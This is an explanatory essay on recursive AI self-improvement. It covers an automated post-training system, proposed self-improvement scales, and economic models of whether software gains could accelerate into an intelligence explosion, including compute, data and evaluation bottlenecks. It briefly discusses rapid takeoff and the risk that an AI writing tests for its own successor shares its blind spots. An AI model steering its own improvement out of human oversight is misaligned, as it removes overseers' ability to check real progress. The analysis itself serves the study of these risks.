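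Shi and colleagues at Amazon built A-Evolve-Training, a system that changes how a model is trained after its main training run. This stage, called post-training, normally takes a research team weeks of trial and error. The system post-trained an NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights and entered it in a public competition on logical puzzles. In each round, eight copies of the same agent started from the same human-written training code. One ran the code unchanged for comparison, and the others each tried a different kind of change. A separate agent collected the results, and another rewrote the search policy, a document setting out what the next eight should try. No person took part between the setup and the final entry.

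| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

When Shi and colleagues reported their results in June 2026, their entry ranked eighth of roughly 4,000, and the best human entry scored 0.87. In round 3, the agents found that the model was weak at equation puzzles. Training it on these raised the internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system took this as a sign that the internal test had become misleading. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and this worked.

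Shi and colleagues call this a discovery about what counts as evidence, and it goes beyond tuning a few settings. But people had written into the system's fixed rules that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was a signal to use. Because the system had a second human-made test to check against, it noticed that the first had failed. It also used the leaderboard to guide its search, so 0.86 may slightly overstate the model's performance, just as public scores may overstate that of the human entries.

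People supplied the original model, the training code, the evaluation and the rules for revising the search policy, and none of these changed. No round started from a model trained in an earlier round. Only the search policy carried over, with the best settings so far and a list of dead ends. In an earlier design, specialized agents built on each other's unfinished work, much as a human team does, but this failed because unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes. The version that worked was less recursive so that its measurements would stay reliable. The evidence comes from one unrepeated campaign on one model and one benchmark. The system has since trained models of 120 and 550 billion weights, but there was no human result to compare them with.

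### A scale for self-improvement

In September 2026 Yi Duan and colleagues, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, released *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which proposes five levels of self-improvement. At the lowest level, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the next, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after its release. At the highest, it keeps refining the methods that improve AI. At every level, an improvement has to last beyond one task and pass to successors, so fixing a single answer does not count.

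On this scale, A-Evolve-Training is above the lowest level because it chose its own changes, but well below the highest because people set the rules by which it learned. Duan and colleagues give no dates, but they expect software engineering to move up the scale more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, where results are harder to check.

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports some of the difficulties they admit. The loop may need enormous computing power and human supervision, and it is pointless if building and testing each model costs more than the improvement is worth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said the scheme describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, was more dismissive. He said computer systems have improved themselves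 for decades, and the hard part is doing the research behind a more powerful successor, including better hardware and thorough real-world tests. The fixed parts of the systems above mostly support his view, although A-Evolve-Training did a small part of that research.

### Whether a mind can design a smarter one

Some critics think the loop must fail because no mind can design one more intelligent than itself. The AI researcher François Chollet argued along these lines in 2017, as did the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in 2021. An older version is called the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall traces it to decades of programs that learned for a while and then stalled. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, one of the founding events of AI, had already listed self-improvement as a topic. The programs that came closest to achieving it were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work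 well before they stalled too. Hall adds that chimpanzees learn but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and that people may have a ceiling of their own.

This argument rests on experience, some of which is out of date. Hall wrote in 2007 that automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI, and he expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. The early programs failed to improve themselves partly because they were bad at programming, which today's models are not. But Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that most loops in which language models improve themselves still level off quickly, especially without an outside source of correct answers.

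Yampolskiy sketches one argument that self-improvement is contradictory, but it does not rule out a program becoming far more capable than it was at the start. In the argument, a program cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. Since the original program could do the rewriting, it could solve the problem after all. This only shows that a program's abilities include those of any program it can turn itself into, in the same sense that a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it.

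A more serious argument, which Yampolskiy takes from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, is that a program that rewrites itself with no outside input cannot give itself much new knowledge. Anyone can reconstruct the nth version from the first version and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits to the shortest description of the program. But the length of a description is a poor measure of ability, because a short program can take a very long time to work out something useful. Real AI systems also get outside input, including data and the results of experiments and tests, which adds information.

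Programs that surpass their makers at narrow tasks are the plainest counterexample to the general claim that makers cannot build something better than themselves. Zhang and colleagues mention the 2017 systems that reached superhuman play at chess and Go by playing against themselves. The designers could not play at that level, but they only had to write a procedure that learns. Chess and Go have clear rules and a reliable score, however, and designing AI systems has much less of either.

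Evolution, which Chalmers also cited, is a broader counterexample. Hall notes that evolution had the same problem as AM, because each new structure made the space of further possibilities larger and harder to search. By that logic, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, but it did not, so there must be some way around the problem. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and nobody knows whether engineers can find the same solution in a reasonable time.

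Hall thought the best reply was the example of the scientific community. A scientist forgets, grows old and can get stuck in one way of seeing a problem, but a community can keep its results and try many approaches, and there is no obvious limit to what it can learn. If people can build one AI as capable as a research scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall also took this as a reason to expect a slower takeoff, because a single human-level machine would not be enough.

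Software is easy to copy, so size may not limit such a community for long, but variety could be harder to get. Salvaggio points out that groups of AI agents are usually copies of the same trained model, and argues that without different inputs they tend to converge on the same ideas. A-Evolve-Training addressed this by assigning each copy a different kind of change to explore, and the Darwin Gödel Machine by keeping its weaker agents. Both methods make the copies try different things, but the copies still draw on a single model's knowledge and habits of thought.

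## When each improvement makes the next one easier

AI can keep improving AI for a long time without producing an intelligence explosion, as in Chalmers's example where the gains halve with each generation. As a system improves, it can do more research, but the next improvement also takes more research to find. Growth speeds up only if the system's research capacity increases faster than the research needed for each improvement.

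### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the quantity at issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to make larger, faster or better-designed minds, and the return is the extra thinking those minds can do.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, so the pile of uranium had a feedback loop from the beginning. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to was called k. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little further. Once k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction. The example shows that a very small change in the return can determine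 whether a loop levels off or keeps growing, though Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

He then described three positions on AI. The first is that self-improvement will fizzle out, with k below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance, so w units of work might improve an AI by only log w. A thousand units would then yield an improvement of about 6.9, and reinvesting those 6.9 would increase the next improvement by less than 0.01.

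In the second position, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above 1. People have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and the world economy has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. AI would gradually raise that rate, perhaps until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the third position, an explosion. One reason was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that large gains in intelligence do not need exponentially more effort. He admitted that this comparison was badly oversimplified. Time is also a poor measure of evolutionary effort, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger. His other reason was that an AI, unlike people, could redesign its own mind.

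Bostrom put the same question into an equation in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is roughly how much effort each unit of improvement takes. When an AI does the design work, its optimization power rises with its intelligence. If the two rise in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly, like the strength of the herd under steady selection. The equation clarifies what people disagree about, but it can't be used to forecast because neither quantity has agreed units.

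### The economists' version

Economists avoid some of this difficulty by measuring the efficiency of AI software instead of its intelligence. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about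 1.1, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The general equation comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, A is software efficiency, R is the research input, c is a constant, and the growth rate of A is

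growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of research changes with the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they duplicate each other's work and take time to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed group of researchers produces smaller percentage gains as A rises.

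When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, because more efficient software means more researchers. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c now includes the fixed amount of hardware. The growth rate rises along with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth therefore accelerates only if r is above 1.

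### Three values of r

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| Months taken by | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third doubling | 6 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 22.4 |
| First ten doublings together | 40 | 120 | 363 |

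Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. This takes a little over three years if r is 1.5, ten years if it is 1, and about thirty if it is 0.7. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote or singularity.

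The first case is probably too fast. When β is 1, an r of 1.5 requires a λ of 1.5, so doubling the research input would almost triple the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. An r of 1.5 could also come from a λ of 1 and a β of two-thirds. The first three doublings would then take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months, and the asymptote would move to about 58 months. The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed also depends on the individual values of λ and β.

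Even if progress slows over time, it could be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling after full automation takes only a month. With r at 0.7 and λ in effect set to 1, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. Society could therefore have very little time to adjust, even as progress slowed.

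### The time each generation takes

The equation assumes that each gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a better training method is of little use to an AI researcher until somebody has trained a system with it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this delay changes the mathematics.

If each round of self-improvement takes a fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is also finite. Growth therefore can't have a vertical asymptote, however large the gains become. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never take less than some minimum time above zero.

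This changes the case in which r was 1.5 and β was 1. Suppose each system does research at a constant pace for three months, and all its gains then arrive at once in its successor. After 36 months, efficiency has risen about 15-fold, compared with about 68-fold on the smooth curve. At 42 months, when the smooth curve has already gone to infinity, the stepped version has reached about 40 times its starting efficiency. It is still accelerating, and it passes 370,000 times its starting efficiency at 60 months. This kind of growth is faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

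Fermi's pile also shows how much generation time matters. The number of neutrons took two minutes to double because a small share of them emerged late, as fission products broke down. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, those released immediately by fission, had given the same k of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Growth has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Halving the time at each step is fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's early calculation about computing speed. Generations that last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. If the times do shrink fast enough, a small fixed gain at each step is sufficient.

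Eth and Davidson had already considered training time as an obstacle and thought it more likely to delay an explosion than prevent one. Developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10 per cent less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Ord replies that such savings would eventually run out. An AI can redesign its tools in seconds, but that is only a small part of what makes it a better researcher. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades. He expects each of these times to fall a long way and then level off.

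If so, growth would speed up while AI replaced human labour and generations got shorter. Once generations could get no shorter, a constant percentage gain per generation would produce fast exponential growth at a steady rate. Growth would then slow as the system approached some limit.

Few if any researchers expect a real system to become infinitely capable, so ruling out the asymptote does not make the process safe. Ord points out that making AI research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. His result matters more for interpreting the evidence. If an AI system improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but this would not show that it was heading for an asymptote.

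### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the most careful estimates in 2024 for the research group Epoch AI, and Eth and Davidson report their results. For image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

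| Area | Central estimate of r | Main weakness as evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Covers training, not running the system |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not computing |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Programs did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Mostly does not use deep learning |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | Mostly do not use deep learning |

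Most of these estimates are above 1, but the image-recognition range includes values well below it. The number of authors is also a crude measure of research effort, because it ignores changes in their ability and computing power. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson suggest an r of about 4, which they describe as very rough. They reach it by comparing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees.

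Eth and Davidson then argue that r could be up to twice as high as these estimates if it includes improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps twice as high again if it includes new abilities as well as more efficient versions of old ones. Their best guess becomes about 1 to 4. But they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past software researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, whereas the supply of chips would stay fixed in a software-only explosion. How much lower r should be depends on how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They put the chance of a software explosion at between 30 and 60 per cent if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene.

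The answer depends more on these adjustments than on the data. Doubling 1.4 twice gives 5.6, while halving it once gives 0.7, and nobody has directly measured the size of either correction. The evidence is reason to take an explosion seriously, but it does not establish that r is above 1. If the true value is close to 1, measurement may not settle the question. Ord adds that r may change over time, so returns measured over a few years cannot confirm or rule out what happens later.

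### Several loops at once

A laboratory today has a partial loop, in which people and AI systems share the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a condition that covers both partial and fully automated loops. The paper uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent.

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8 per cent, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect the rate of discovery directly, because they provide ideas to build on but use up the easy discoveries. If that direct elasticity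 is 0.3, the total is 0.7. The total has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate without more people, data or computing power, so progress in this example would slow down. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the condition reduces to r > 1, where r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

To apply the condition to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

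return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is again r, the rate at which software improves divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Assuming both triple every year, the return is 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency raises the score by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

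Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort, so the loop would not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

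The conclusion is sensitive to some of the other inputs, however. The assumption that software efficiency triples each year comes from a study of the main training run. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, by Anson Ho, puts progress across all AI software at tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the gain of 9 per cent they calculated. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold on either assumption. They also believe that the gain per point has been rising, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent increase. The calculation is a reasonable argument that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period, but weak evidence about the next year or two.

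Even a self-sustaining loop might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Improvement in the narrow ones is enough to sustain the loop. An AI could keep getting better at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at less well-defined work. Advances in the narrow tasks could later improve broad capabilities too, for example if the AI discovered how to make systems learn from far fewer examples.

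Acceleration could also be brief. If AI can improve only some of the processes used to train a model, the others soon account for most of the cost, and progress stalls unless AI learns to improve them too. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

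Better AI also earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for the chips and data needed to improve AI further. In 2026, Tom Davidson and three co-authors worked out the general condition for growth to accelerate through such connected loops, which can happen even when no single loop is strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave these financial loops out of their calibration, partly because the large ones would be slower. Even if the core loop is below the threshold, growth in the AI industry as a whole could therefore still accelerate.

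### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion assume growth that experience of research does not support. They assume that each gain in intelligence will produce further gains at least as large, until machines are far more intelligent than people. One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years or so took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

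He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In areas such as chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence scales the same way, a machine with a thousand times the computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent. This resembles the logarithmic returns in Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario.

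The equation already accounts for the first objection, diminishing returns, through β. Thorstad's own example suggests that these need not outweigh the growth in research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, which implies an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson give similar figures for the cost of computing, with an r of about 7 over the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. They warn that these figures may be too high, because factories also gained from experience and larger scale. Chips became much harder to improve, but if the supply of researchers had grown as fast as chip density, progress would have accelerated.

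This weakens the objection but does not show that the opposite is true. People designed the chips, and the chips did not add a matching number of new designers. The high return also came from hardware, and the estimates for software are lower and less certain.

Ord's discussion of measurement provides a reply to the second objection. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in a program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. But that also makes it harder for defenders to claim that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

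The useful measure of ability in this loop is how much research a system can do. Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Linear progress on tests would be enough for an explosion if each extra point multiplied research output by a large enough factor. The threshold of 15 per cent per point is an estimate of that factor, and the figure of 9 per cent suggests that AI has not reached it.

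Experiments with AI agents give Thorstad some further support. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while the returns to human labour declined much less. Running such an agent for longer would therefore add little to the loop, though a more capable agent might keep finding improvements. The test also covered only one training problem, so it cannot show how research in general would go.

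The objection is strongest as a claim about how long growth could continue. Eth and Davidson accept that even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it must fall to zero once the available hardware allows no further improvement. They expect that limit to be far away. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would therefore allow almost a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings, even before AI surpassed it. But the estimate leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a newborn's brain.

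## Compute, experiments and other limits on the loop

An AI laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times as fast, because researchers also need chips for experiments, time to train new models, data to train them on, and tests to distinguish better models from worse ones. For now, they need people to do whatever AI cannot. Extra intelligence does not directly supply any of these, although it can often help researchers do more with what they have.

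### The slowest part sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI could do 90 days' worth of the work, and the other 10 days' worth has to go at today's speed. If the AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast as before. If it works a hundred times as fast, the whole runs 9.2 times as fast. Even if its part takes no time at all, the project still takes 10 days, which gives the tenfold limit mentioned earlier. When a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

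1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The ceiling of ten lasts only while the slow part stays at 10 per cent of the original work. If AI also takes on half of that part, the ceiling rises to 20, and if only 1 per cent is left, it rises to 100.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this difference. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The first effect alone eventually reaches the ceiling, but the second keeps raising it. Progress therefore depends as much on how fast the human share shrinks as on how fast the AI works.

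Nobody knows which tasks will stay with people longest, but one candidate is research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth trying. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work in which fast enough automation of software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but it has no data on how strong the bottlenecks are. A laboratory can also reorganize to reduce the slow human work, for example by having people check only a sample of results, but this risks missing more mistakes.

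### Labour and compute

Developers usually find out whether an idea works by running experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments.

Full automation would add many AI researchers but no chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing than today's systems, and that all of OpenAI's capacity for running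 models would go to research. AI researchers also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

How much these extra researchers would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Economists often use this formula:

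speed of progress = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and with compute fixed, the speed of progress cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) times today's. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and a γ of 0.1 again limits progress to ten times today's speed.

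| σ | Maximum speed if γ is 1/2 | Maximum speed if γ is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Small changes in σ make an enormous difference, and so does γ when σ is close to 1.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute use and compute prices. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs should raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent.

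The first version of the model treats research compute as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between compute and researchers. On that estimate, the two are good substitutes, and a software explosion is possible as long as r is above 1.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so its input is research compute divided by the compute used to train those models. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more large experiments. With σ below 1, an explosion would require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed staff of human researchers could have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

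The two versions disagree because the relative prices they use moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that the experiments were essential. More efficient algorithms do not help in the second version, because they cut the cost of the experiment and of the full training run by the same proportion.

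Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. Epoch's estimate for 2024 puts research compute at about nine times training compute, although the two may define research differently. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good reason to think it did. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, so the second estimate depends on how staff numbers moved with prices. The first result is also less robust than they say. When they calculate compute prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Their study is more useful for showing that the dispute depends on whether experiments have to grow along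 with the models.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson addresses the objection that compute will limit software progress in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch had taken an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Estimates from the rest of the economy put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the current pace.

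Davidson replies that these estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Labour and capital also seem to replace each other more easily over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit the new mix, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

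Research needs experiments, and Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. This does not help if only experiments near the size of the largest models count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson answers that laboratories may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the number of large experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over ten years without slowing progress in algorithms. Growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect are consistent with that fall. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year.

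The historical point is good evidence that large experiments were not the only constraint. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute and research staff were both growing at the time. Some improvements also help only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that training algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would not help at all until someone built a bigger computer.

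Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, because unlimited talent could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every part of the system. His judgement is informed, partly by talking to AI researchers, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. Finally, he argues that AI can improve in several ways, including through better scaffolds and data, and that compute limits would have to block all of them.

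Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 for AI research, and that this would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the effect. With γ at a half, a thousandfold increase in labour gives a speed-up of about 32 if σ is 1 but about 10 if σ is 0.83. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. An explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without more hardware.

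Even with σ at exactly 1, where there is no ceiling, compute could still stop the acceleration. Only labour's share of the research effort grows, so r has to be multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is compute's share. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put γ at about two-thirds, which cuts the returns roughly threefold and leaves them below 1. Chan and colleagues, citing the same work, give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research before any such correction. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6. The case for a software explosion therefore requires either that thinking replace compute more easily than it does at σ = 1, or that the uncorrected returns be higher.

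### Training time and data

The length of a training run limits how short a generation can be. Developers can shorten the runs or upgrade an existing model several times after its main training run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

Data poses a different problem, because waiting longer does not necessarily produce more of it. Language models learned mostly from internet text, which is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, models now generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, which works because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research has some of the same advantage, since an agent can change training code and measure the result.

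Biological experiments are slower and more expensive, and their results are noisier. A smarter system could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but cells would still grow at their own speed. A shortage of real-world data could therefore slow AI's progress in biology without stopping the core loop, another example of the gap between narrow and broad capability. Data could also limit the core loop itself. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that most of what looks like progress in algorithms has been progress in data. If he is right, the loop depends heavily on whether AI can improve training data as readily as it improves code. Filtering internet text seems to give a one-time boost, but the supply of tasks for models to practise on could keep growing, with AI systems designing some of them.

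### Telling whether a successor is better

The loop also needs a reliable way to keep real improvements and discard changes that only look like them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions this as a reason self-improvement might fizzle out fairly soon, since developers may be unable to scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough without losing quality.

Small improvements are hard to measure partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a developer tests two models on separate sets of problems, and each model solves about half of them. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with reasonable confidence takes about 200 problems per model, while detecting a difference of one point takes about 20,000. A test that large is manageable if each problem takes a few seconds, but very expensive if each is a month-long research project, which is what a developer would most want to test in an AI researcher.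 Giving both models the same problems reduces the number needed, but that number still rises steeply as the improvements get smaller.

A test can also measure the wrong thing, as the internal score did in the third round of A-Evolve-Training. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fair test of a new architecture may require a large training run. A smarter system could write harder tests and find flaws in old ones. But if it writes the tests for its own successor, the tests may miss the same flaws it does, so people or some independent measurement would have to remain in the loop for longer than the coding itself requires.

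### Chips, power and physics

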